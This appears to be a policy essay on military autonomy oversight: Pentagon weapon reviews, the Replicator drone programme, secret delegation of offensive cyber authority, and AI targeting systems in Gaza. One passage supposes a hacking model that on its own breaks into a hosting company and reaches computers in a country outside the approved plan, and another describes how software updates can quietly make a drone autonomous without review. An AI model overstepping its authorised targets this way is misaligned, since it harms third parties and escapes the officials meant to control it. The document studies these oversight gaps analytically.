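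If Horowitz is right that the checklist mostly repeats existing rules, its main value is that senior leaders have to read it. He says it prompts them to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows". A weapon under review needs the approval of two named civilians, who cannot easily claim afterwards that nobody told them what it did. This applies only to weapons that reach them, and outsiders have little way of knowing which ones do. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent. When a reporter asked about them later in 2023, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

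## The review in use: the public record and the Replicator drone programme

The Pentagon has at least once said how many weapons needed senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Gregory Allen of CSIS noted that no part of the department had sought a review by 2022.

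The answers became vaguer after the Pentagon revised the directive. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, campaigners at a briefing asked whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old version. According to Human Rights Watch, an official replied that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to decide which to review, but that he could not comment on individual weapons, although the campaigners had not asked him to name one. Michael Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, gave DefenseScoop a similar answer that summer.

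In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had "started" the review process, but that it was hard to say more because "it's not unclassified". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

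Nobody at the Pentagon appears to have given a number in public since. Horowitz wrote about the review at length in May 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, but the weapons he imagined needing it do not exist yet, and his main real example, the Phalanx gun, is exempt. In a primer updated in November 2022, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. By March 2026 it wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing them or had already done so.

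### Explaining the silence

The meaning of the 2019 statement depends heavily on the word "required". According to Breaking Defense, it could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that the deputy secretary had waived the review for every weapon that needed it.

A weapon might also have been exempt, perhaps because somebody designed or described it to fit an exemption. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense an example of how far the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might stretch. A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the dog wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having sought senior approval, so long as it did not target people.

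The directive may instead have discouraged proposals, since an engineer who shares the mistaken belief that it bans autonomous weapons will not propose one. Or the reviews may have taken place in secret, which would explain the answers since 2023 but not the one in 2019, unless the spokesperson was wrong.

These explanations would leave different traces in the Pentagon's files.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
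|---|---|
| No weapon qualified | Technical inspections that find no weapon able to select its own targets outside the exempt uses |
| Exemption by design | Exemption documents for weapons whose makers had recently disabled a mode or redescribed the mission |
| Waiver | A request from one of the four officials entitled to make it, and the deputy secretary's approval |
| Secrecy | Classified approvals, or a classified total above zero |
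| Deterred proposals | Abandoned designs, and enquiries to the working group that never became requests |

Deterrence would be the hardest to establish, because an engineer who drops an idea before writing it down leaves no file. Exemptions before 2023 would also be difficult to trace, since the old directive did not require offices to document them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer 2023 procedure would give commanders and project managers a "green light", which suggests a partial test. If he was right and confusion had been the main obstacle, requests for review should have risen after 2023, but only people with access to the number of requests can check.

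The change from an answer to a refusal is weak evidence that the total has risen above zero. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the total is still zero or has risen, and that officials would keep quiet about a zero 20 per cent of the time and about a higher number 90 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the outsider should raise the chance of a higher number from 50 to about 82 per cent (0.9 divided by 1.1). But if the Pentagon had adopted a rule of refusing every such question, the outsider's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

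Deterrence and exemption are the most plausible explanations for the years before 2019, because Allen and Horowitz both describe officials who misunderstood the policy, and there is no public sign of a waiver. The expert's remark in August 2023 makes secrecy more likely for the later years, though the "process" that had started might have been only the working group's early advice.

### Replicator

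On 28 August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. If an enemy had to fire a much more expensive missile to stop each one, the exchange would favour the United States even when the missile hit. Officials drew on the war in Ukraine, where observers thought Ukrainian forces might be using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

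Officials confirmed the names of four systems:

- the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which circles before it dives on a target;
- two of Anduril's drones, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X;
- the C-100, a drone from Performance Drone Works.

Press reports also listed an underwater vehicle and an interceptor called the DroneHunter. The Pentagon described the rest only as surface vessels, aircraft and counter-drone systems "of various sizes and payloads". When Hicks confirmed the first deliveries, she did not say which systems had arrived, how many, or who had received them, according to Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*.

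The Pentagon asked to move $300 million to Replicator from elsewhere in its 2023 budget. This step, known as reprogramming, needs the consent of a few committees but no vote of the full Congress. The Pentagon also secured $200 million in 2024 appropriations and requested $500 million for 2025. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the normal purchasing system could seldom move as fast as Replicator required, and did so only when it worked outside the usual budgeting rules.

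Some members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information about the programme. They asked the Pentagon to brief them on what the systems were, what they could do and how units would use them. In January 2026, five months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still described the department as reportedly in the process of providing those briefings.

Meanwhile, officials kept reporting success. In December 2024 Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office running Replicator, said it was "in good shape" to provide thousands of systems by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards that goal, Responsible Statecraft reports.

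By August 2025 only hundreds of drones had arrived. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). He still declared "mission accomplished", according to the headline of Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025). The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

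The innovation unit and its suppliers knew how many drones they had delivered, while the public had only official assurances that the programme was on track. The Pentagon chose this arrangement deliberately. Some defenders argue that Replicator's main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys equipment, and by that measure a few hundred drones in two years might count as progress. But without the delivery figures, members of Congress could not easily judge either the official assurances or this defence.

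The Pentagon then split the programme. It began handing the first phase to the military services, and in August 2025 it gave the second phase, defences against small drones, to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Konrad Defense, a small website, relays reports that Replicator also continued as a group under Special Operations Command, working on larger attack drones for the Pacific. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Task Force 401 now belongs to a purchasing office for unmanned systems, whose work is meant to support the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026.

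### What officials said about the directive

Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems. That was fair as a general point, since she had also mentioned sensors and supply vehicles, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. But the Switchblade 600 is a weapon, and the Altius-600 is one of the drones that could attack without an operator, according to Just Security.

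Hicks added that the military had used autonomous weapons for decades and kept getting better at it, mentioning Aegis destroyers and Phalanx. Both are defensive systems, so their record gives little guidance about a drone sent out to find and attack targets.

Officials do not appear to have said publicly whether any particular Replicator weapon was reviewed, exempt or covered by a waiver. The Congressional Research Service lists whether the programme is consistent with the directive as an open issue for Congress. In August 2025, an official of the innovation unit called Replicator a "prototype effort". That label could not have removed the need for approval, because the 2023 directive counts operational use of a prototype as fielding.

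Hicks had signed the revised directive and launched Replicator with a two-year deadline. As deputy secretary, she alone could waive the review to help meet that deadline. There is no public evidence that she did, but any waiver for Replicator would have come from the person most publicly committed to its timetable.

### How an update can add autonomy

A military service might field a drone as semi-autonomous. Its software finds vehicles, an operator picks one on a screen, and the drone attacks it. The first update lets the software recognise more kinds of vehicle. The second lets the drone keep following the chosen vehicle when jamming cuts the radio link. If the drone then loses sight of that vehicle, the third update sends it after the closest match in the area.

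After the third update the drone can attack a target that no operator selected, so it is now an autonomous weapon. The airframe, the warhead and the operator's screen have not changed. The programmers could honestly describe the update as a fix for lost links.

Separate suppliers make such a change harder to see. The Air Force has bought its first drone wingmen from Anduril and General Atomics, while six other companies compete to write the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). For Replicator, the Pentagon hired seven companies to support autonomy and command software. One official said the second batch of purchases would probably focus on software that let different systems work together "to create lethal effects". If one company's drone spots a vehicle and another's attacks it without a human decision in between,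 each company might truthfully say that its product does not select and engage targets alone.

Paragraph 4.1.b of the Department of Defense's directive, which covers adding autonomy to an existing weapon, should apply to the third update. Unlike the rule for weapons that officials have already approved, it applies whether or not the change is substantial. Paragraph 2.12.c also makes the commanders who run operations responsible for preventing unapproved modifications that would let a weapon work outside its exemption.

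Someone still has to notice that the drone has changed category. The office that bought it should have documented the drone's exemption, but the directive sets no date after fielding for checking whether the exemption still holds. Testing is more likely to catch this, because testers must look for new operating states when the software changes. But they would see the new behaviour only if they jammed the link and hid the original target in the same trial.

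Testers might have many updates to examine. By August 2024 the Pentagon had awarded Replicator contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts with more than 50 major subcontracts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). If each effort produced one update a month, testers would have 360 a year.

The programmer would be the first to know of a change to the drone's software. The programme office might learn of it from the release notes, and the operator perhaps only when the drone hit something he had not chosen. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI weapons and tools. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor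 the projects after deployment. The survey suggests that some teams had not settled who would do this monitoring. It does not show that the monitoring of fielded drones has failed, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

The chief AI officer, who is supposed to monitor AI in autonomous weapons, also no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. According to the GAO, the officer did so until August 2025 but now works under the research chief.

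If a leader approved the drone as semi-autonomous and never heard about the third update, that would be drift. It would be closer to chosen ignorance if the leader knew that updates might remove the operator's choice and did not ask for a report. There is no public evidence that either has happened to a Replicator weapon, but so little information has been released that there might be none even if it had.

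### Which secrets protect the weapons

The Pentagon attributed its silence about Replicator to operational security. Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". There is a reasonable case for this secrecy. An enemy that does not know whether it faces 500 drones or 5,000 has to prepare for the larger number. If it learns which models are coming, it can look for a cheap way to jam them or shoot them down, and the drones would lose their cost advantage.

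The Pentagon has since published many such figures. On 4 November 2026 it announced that it had supplied American forces in the Middle East that year with over 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 surface and underwater vessels, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). It had also disclosed a plan to buy about 60,000 small drones (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

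The announcement shows that the Pentagon does not regard every count by type and region as too dangerous to publish. The earlier secrecy may still have been justified. A large number can deter an enemy, while a few hundred drones where officials had promised thousands might encourage one, and conditions in the Middle East differ from those in the Pacific. The announcement did not disclose how many of the systems could select their own targets. About 94 per cent of the total was counter-drone equipment, much of which might be exempt from senior review.

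The case for secrecy is much weaker for the number of reviews and waivers. Knowing that officials reviewed three weapons and waived the review for a fourth would not help an enemy jam any of them. The Pentagon disclosed the total in 2019, when it was zero. A small total could reveal something if it rose just as a known drone entered service, and a sudden run of waivers might suggest preparations for an operation. Publishing annual totals after a delay would avoid most of that risk. The total might also confirm that the United States has autonomous attack weapons, but a sensible enemy would already plan for that possibility because the directive openly permits them.

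The Pentagon can brief members of Congress in private, so the need to keep secrets from China also doesn't explain why they had trouble getting information. Congress has since required annual reports on autonomous weapons and notice of any waiver.

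## Offensive cyber operations since 2018: authority delegated in secret

The Pentagon kept Replicator's delivery figures secret, but the directive that governed its weapons was public. The rules for offensive cyber operations, which break into foreign computers to disrupt them or to prepare to do so, are secret. In August 2018 President Trump moved many decisions about these operations from the White House to the Pentagon. The congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon waited more than 17 months to read the document that made this change.

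### What the memorandum changed

The previous rules, which Barack Obama issued in October 2012 as Presidential Policy Directive 20, were also secret. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* recounts that the Guardian published them in June 2013 from material leaked by Edward Snowden. The White House sent the directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, to 18 officials, including the secretaries of commerce and energy. Former officials have said that significant operations needed approval from several agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

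Trump replaced that directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Little of it is public. The Pentagon's general counsel has said that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive" operations. People familiar with the policy told the Washington Post in 2018 that the military could skip the lengthy approval process if an operation fell below the "use of force" and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. The legal scholar Robert Chesney quotes that account in *U.S. Cyber Command and the Russian Grid* (2019) and concludes that the president must still be involved in operations above that threshold.

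NSPM-13 resembles the advance authority that Eisenhower gave his nuclear commanders, but they usually had to try to reach him first, whereas the defence secretary can apparently use this authority even when the president is available. The justification is speed, because the next software update may close a way into a foreign network.

Congress had made it easier to delegate this authority by classing secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity" in the defence act of August 2018. The president therefore does not have to sign a written "finding" before they go ahead. Since 1974 a finding has been required before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carries out covert action, meaning operations abroad that are meant to conceal the American role. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, explains that this requirement stops a president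 from plausibly denying knowledge of a programme. An administration that knows the president will be answerable has more reason to reject bad ideas.

The same act let the president and the defence secretary authorise US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to act against sustained cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Around the midterm elections that autumn, Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation.

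### The Russian power grid

Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in the New York Times on 15 June that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to President Vladimir Putin. Two administration officials said they believed nobody had briefed Trump in any detail about the code. Pentagon and intelligence officials described "broad hesitation" about giving him details of operations against Russia, because he might countermand them or discuss them with foreign officials. They added that the new law did not require them to brief him.

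Trump called a newspaper's report on US hacking of Russia's power grid "a virtual act of Treason" in one tweet and "NOT TRUE!" in the next, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US ‘treason’* (2019). The newspaper replied that it had described the article to government officials before publication and that they had raised no security concerns.

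The evidence that officials kept the operation from Trump is suggestive but thin, because the sources were anonymous and two of them reported only a belief. Trump's denial does little to settle the matter. He did not specify what was untrue, and if officials had told him nothing, he might sincerely have thought the whole story false. If the Times was right on both points, officials were more comfortable with a newspaper reporting the operation than with explaining it to the president.

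Chesney considers why an operation against a national power grid would not need the president's approval. Officials probably counted planting code that could cut off the power as preparation, below the threshold in NSPM-13, because planting it does not itself cause an outage. He allows that the intrusions may also have been narrower than the article implied. He suggests that in an ordinary administration, one might want the president involved as soon as an operation creates the capability to do such damage. He thinks the officials were right about the law and right to worry about telling Trump, but he finds the episode "quite unsettling" for civilian control.

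Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong leads to a harsher judgment. An official who hides an operation because the president might cancel it takes that decision away from him. A civilian may still have approved it, since NSPM-13 gives the defence secretary that authority. But if Trump would have stopped the operation, this was drift, and his officials deliberately kept him from noticing. He had made that easier by giving up the procedure that would have brought the operation to him.

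### Congress asks to read the rules

On 28 February 2019 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee on emerging threats wrote to Trump asking for the memorandum, NSPM-13. The Daily Caller News Foundation lists the signatories as Adam Smith, Mac Thornberry, Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik. They had clearance for classified information, and committee leaders had also asked for the memorandum at public hearings. In July the House voted to require the White House to hand over every such memorandum on military cyber operations. Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019) reports that Langevin, whose subcommittee oversaw cyber programmes, could not recall an administration withholding "a document of this significance".

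Senators were less bothered. Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, told Roll Call that he was "very comfortable" with the several briefings he had received and did not need the text. Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said twice that he had "had some briefings" when a reporter asked whether he had requested or seen the text. McCubbins, who thought legislators could oversee an agency without mastering the details, would probably sympathise, but legislators who have only been briefed do not know what the briefer left out.

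Input's *The White House is broadening the country's use of cyber weaponry* reports that a senior administration official later claimed the rules had been available to Congress all along and that "No one took us up on it". The claim is hard to believe after a letter from four committee leaders, and the official gave no details of the offer.

Congress finally used the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 20 December 2019, to require access to the memorandums. The act gave the president 30 days to let the committees read them if they asked, C4ISRNET reported. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy*, a House aide said this would end any claim that the law did not require the administration to share them.

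Members of both armed services committees then read NSPM-13. Langevin said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. His reaction makes the White House's long refusal to share the document look rather pointless. Congress was uninformed because the White House had deliberately withheld it, not because of drift. Legislation closed the gap only after Cyber Command had been operating under the new rules for more than a year.

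### The CIA, and changes up to 2026

Dorfman, Zetter and colleagues (2020), citing former officials, reported in Yahoo News that Trump had also signed a secret finding in 2018 giving the CIA more freedom over the kinds of cyber operation it conducted and whom it targeted. The officials said the agency had since carried out covert operations against Iran and other targets. According to Gizmodo's *Trump Gave CIA Free Rein in Cyberspace*, the finding named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but officials could read it to cover others. The CIA had wanted such powers since George W. Bush's presidency, according to Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020).

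*CIA received more offensive hacking powers in 2018*, a news summary, reports that approval from the National Security Council could take years under the earlier process. It reports at least a dozen operations since the change. Some intelligence officials welcomed the new freedom as "a needed reform".

A presidential finding is supposed to make the president answerable for covert action. On this account, Trump signed one that covered a whole class of operations, which the CIA could then approve itself. He remained responsible for operations he might never hear about. He delegated this authority knowingly, but voters learned of it only from a leak two years later.

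Joe Biden's administration opened a review of NSPM-13, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Kennedy had hesitated to withdraw Eisenhower's delegation for fear of the Pentagon, by Blair's account; Biden also faced resistance from Congress. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, opposed efforts to "pull back the delegation" and add oversight, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. He and Senator Angus King, an independent, also wrote to Biden that changing the policy would harm national security.

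Congress meanwhile widened the military's authority. In December 2022 it allowed the president to use Cyber Command against a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the government or critical infrastructure by any foreign power, not just the four countries it had named in 2018. A year later it authorised cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations involved in trafficking across the southern border.

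On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that extends delegation to private companies. Vetted American contractors may spy on and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal organisations under federal direction, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The departments of Homeland Security and Justice lead the programme (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, 2026). A company needs the government's written approval before it disrupts anything, and the approval process resembles the one in NSPM-13, according to the legal briefing *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. The memorandum is public but has a classified annex.

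### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has built up a fairly thick set of reporting duties for military cyber operations. These are the main ones in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* and the sections that follow it, as they stood in August 2025:

| What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|
| A "sensitive" cyber operation | Within 48 hours after the operation |
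| Use of a cyber capability as a weapon | Within 48 hours after use |
| Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
| All military cyber operations, including secret ones | Every quarter, in a briefing |
| New authority the president delegates to the defence secretary | Within 15 days |
| A plan the secretary approves under that authority, with its objectives and a list of countries | Within 15 days |
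| A summary of all named operations meant to have an effect | By 1 March each year |

The two 15-day notices go to the armed services committees, and the others go to the appropriations committees as well. Congress added the 15-day notices and the annual report in the same act that forced the release of NSPM-13. If a president now delegates new authority over cyber operations, the committees should learn of it in about two weeks.

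The 48-hour notice for sensitive operations covers fewer operations than its name suggests. It applies only to operations that the armed forces carry out and that are intended to affect a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also meet at least one further test, such as carrying a medium or high risk of side effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The Pentagon assesses these risks itself. If it rates them all as low, it need not send the notice unless the side effects turn out to be worse than expected or the defence secretary decides to report the operation anyway.

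The 48-hour rule might not have covered the Russian grid operation. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the rule would not change the oversight of operations that merely prepare for a later attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, but it still requires an intended effect, which dormant code arguably does not yet have. The quarterly briefing should cover such code, and the 15-day notice of a plan might too. Neither rule requires anyone to brief the president, so senators could know more about an operation in Russia than he does.

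Covert action is exempt from both 48-hour notices and has its own reporting rules, which apply to the CIA's operations. The notice for sensitive operations also appears not to cover the contractors in the 2026 programme, because they are not part of the armed forces.

These duties matter more for cyber operations than for bombing, because "fire-alarm" oversight depends on somebody noticing a problem, and the owner of a hacked power station may not notice the hack.

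### When the software does the hacking

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so none of its tests or approvals apply to a hacking tool, however independently it works. This exclusion mattered less when people chose most of the steps in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network unaided in every completed run.

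Suppose Cyber Command tells a model of this kind to shut down a foreign hacking group's servers. The model finds that the group rents them from a hosting company. It breaks into the company's own systems because that is easiest, and from there reaches machines in a second country. Each step helps carry out the order, but the model has chosen whose computers to attack, and the plan the defence secretary approved may have listed only the first country.

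A hacking model that chooses its own targets in this way does not need the senior review that a drone doing the same would need. It still needs a legal review if the military intends it as a weapon, and NSPM-13 reportedly limits how much harm it may do without the president's involvement. Both safeguards depend on someone predicting what the model will do, but nobody has to show senior reviewers that the prediction is reliable.

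There is a reasonable case for separate rules, because most cyber operations kill nobody, some effects are reversible, and requirements for a missile's seeker would make little sense for a program that moves between computers. But that case supports writing a suitable review, and the existing notices are a poor substitute because they do not require the Pentagon to report how much of an operation the software decided. The notices could also come late. The Pentagon must report a sensitive operation within 48 hours "following such operation", so if a model worked inside a network for months, the Pentagon's lawyers might argue that the 48 hours did not start until the model stopped.

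### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes this problem in general terms. The outer box is secrecy, which hides a national security programme from the public and most legislators. The inner box is the AI itself, whose reasoning may be obscure even to people with clearance to examine it. Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, argues that those who usually check secret programmes (Congress, the courts, government lawyers and inspectors general) will find this increasingly difficult.

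*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, argues that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may not be eager to find out, because both parties regard AI as vital to competition with China. Deeks uses autonomous cyber operations to show how states could unintentionally commit hostile acts, and then end up in armed conflict, before Congress could respond.

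NSPM-13 posed only the outer-box problem, secrecy. Langevin could understand it once he had it, because it was an ordinary document. If the secret had been an AI model built for hacking, he would have learned much less from being allowed to read it.

Deeks's main remedy is a framework statute that would restrict the government's riskiest uses of AI in national security and require reports like those for covert action and risky cyber operations. It would ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. It would also require notice of certain decisions about AI, on the model of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires presidents to tell Congress when they send forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after a set period unless Congress approves.

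Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, agrees that reports to Congress would be an improvement but doubts that existing reporting models fit. Those models are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that supports a battlefield headquarters may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted to hear about. It might also need simulations or case studies to understand what it was told, and Patel asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to judge that material.

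Her objection is strong for headquarters software but somewhat weaker for cyber operations, which usually have a name, a plan and a list of countries. It would be strong again if Cyber Command left AI models running permanently inside foreign networks. The command's strategy already leans in that direction. In 2018 its commander called for continuous engagement with adversaries as close as possible to where their attacks begin.

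Another weakness of the War Powers Resolution as a model is its reliance on the word "hostilities," which Chesney explains the executive branch has interpreted mainly by asking whether American troops are in danger. By that reading, cyber operations on their own do not trigger the law's 60-day limit, and even the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not. An AI notice requirement that used the same word would not cover systems that keep soldiers out of danger. Congress would do better to define the trigger by what the software does or the damage it could cause.

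Deeks also wants the executive branch to practise "radical transparency" by telling the public why it uses AI, how it tests its data, and how it trains people not to defer to the machine. She cites Directive 3000.09 as an example. Patel is not optimistic, given how much the agencies like secrecy, and warns that their explanations could be boilerplate. She would also have agencies publish summaries of the inventories of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum requires them to keep. Congress set a precedent when it made the government review for release the major opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the public learned a good deal about programmes that officials had long hidden.

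Deeks also sees that court as a check, and expects it to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates before it approves surveillance. Patel is not sure that it would, and suggests that Congress require those disclosures. She is more sceptical of Deeks's idea that technology companies might act as a check, since they have been pressing the government to adopt AI and warning it against regulation.

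Deeks's most promising proposal is an expert oversight board with access to classified information, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch. Such a board could hire specialists to test a system and report how it behaves, whereas most of the other remedies would pass more documents to people who may not be able to interpret them. Patel supports the idea but warns that the existing board would need a much wider remit and far more resources, at a time when the administration was cutting oversight staff.

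## AI-recommended targets in Gaza and in the 2026 campaign against Iran

Patel worries about headquarters software that runs all day and influences thousands of decisions. That worry already applies to the choice of what to bomb. Israel used target-recommendation systems in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used one against Iran in 2026. Both militaries say humans decide what to strike, but people involved in both campaigns have described human checks that were very short or relied on the same information as the software.

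### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender recommends people as targets. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, the system analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. Its engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find other people who resemble them. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described such a machine in a book he wrote under a pen name. He wanted it to remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. His examples of suspicious traits included sharing a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

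The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and facilities as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. None of these systems fires a weapon. An analyst is supposed to check each recommendation, and an officer approves the strike.

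Abraham's account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used these systems. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

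Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. If each name took an hour, the same 26 people would need almost six months without a day off. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks would have needed many more analysts to check it properly.

Checking a target's sex would also have missed most of the mistakes the officers described, because many of the people wrongly marked were men. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and people who had taken over a militant's old phone.

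The officers also said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. To save time, the army used software to estimate how many people were in a house. If the army thought half a neighbourhood had left, the program counted five people in a house that normally held ten. But families tend to leave together, so some of those houses would have been empty and others full. If the army struck after an alert that a man had come home, it was more likely to hit a full house.

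The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It told Abraham that its systems were "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permissible to attack.

The military's denial does not fully contradict the officers' account, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male has in some sense examined the target, and a record of that check might show only that somebody approved the name. However, the account comes from only six anonymous sources, none of whom could have seen every unit's practice.

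### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender misidentified 3,700 people. That figure depends on the sample representing the whole list, the checkers being right, and the error rate staying the same as the list changed. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions. The sample size and the higher error rates are invented for illustration.

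| Assumption | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the whole list is wrong | 3,700 |
| The sample was 300 names with 30 errors, allowing for chance alone | About 2,400 to 5,000 |
| The checkers missed further errors amounting to 5 per cent of the list | 5,550 |
| The 10,000 lowest-scoring names are wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the rest 10 per cent | 5,700 |

The last row matters most for oversight because the officers said the required score kept changing. When commanders lower it to get more targets, the names they add have the lowest scores on the list. An average error rate from an earlier, stricter list will then understate the error rate among the new names.

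These figures cover everyone marked, and the army did not attack all of them. Misidentification probably caused the smaller part of the harm. In 1,000 strikes on homes, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 100 wrongly chosen targets. If each strike killed an average of two bystanders, well below the reported limit, 2,000 bystanders would die. Even if Lavender had made no errors, bystanders living with real militants would still have died, because officers had permission to kill them.

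### The order of 7 October

Israel's military leadership, not the software, set the limit on civilian deaths. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) reported that the leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and minor sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In those earlier wars, officers usually had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post. Common Dreams relayed that a second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The Times reported that the high command removed that cap two days later.

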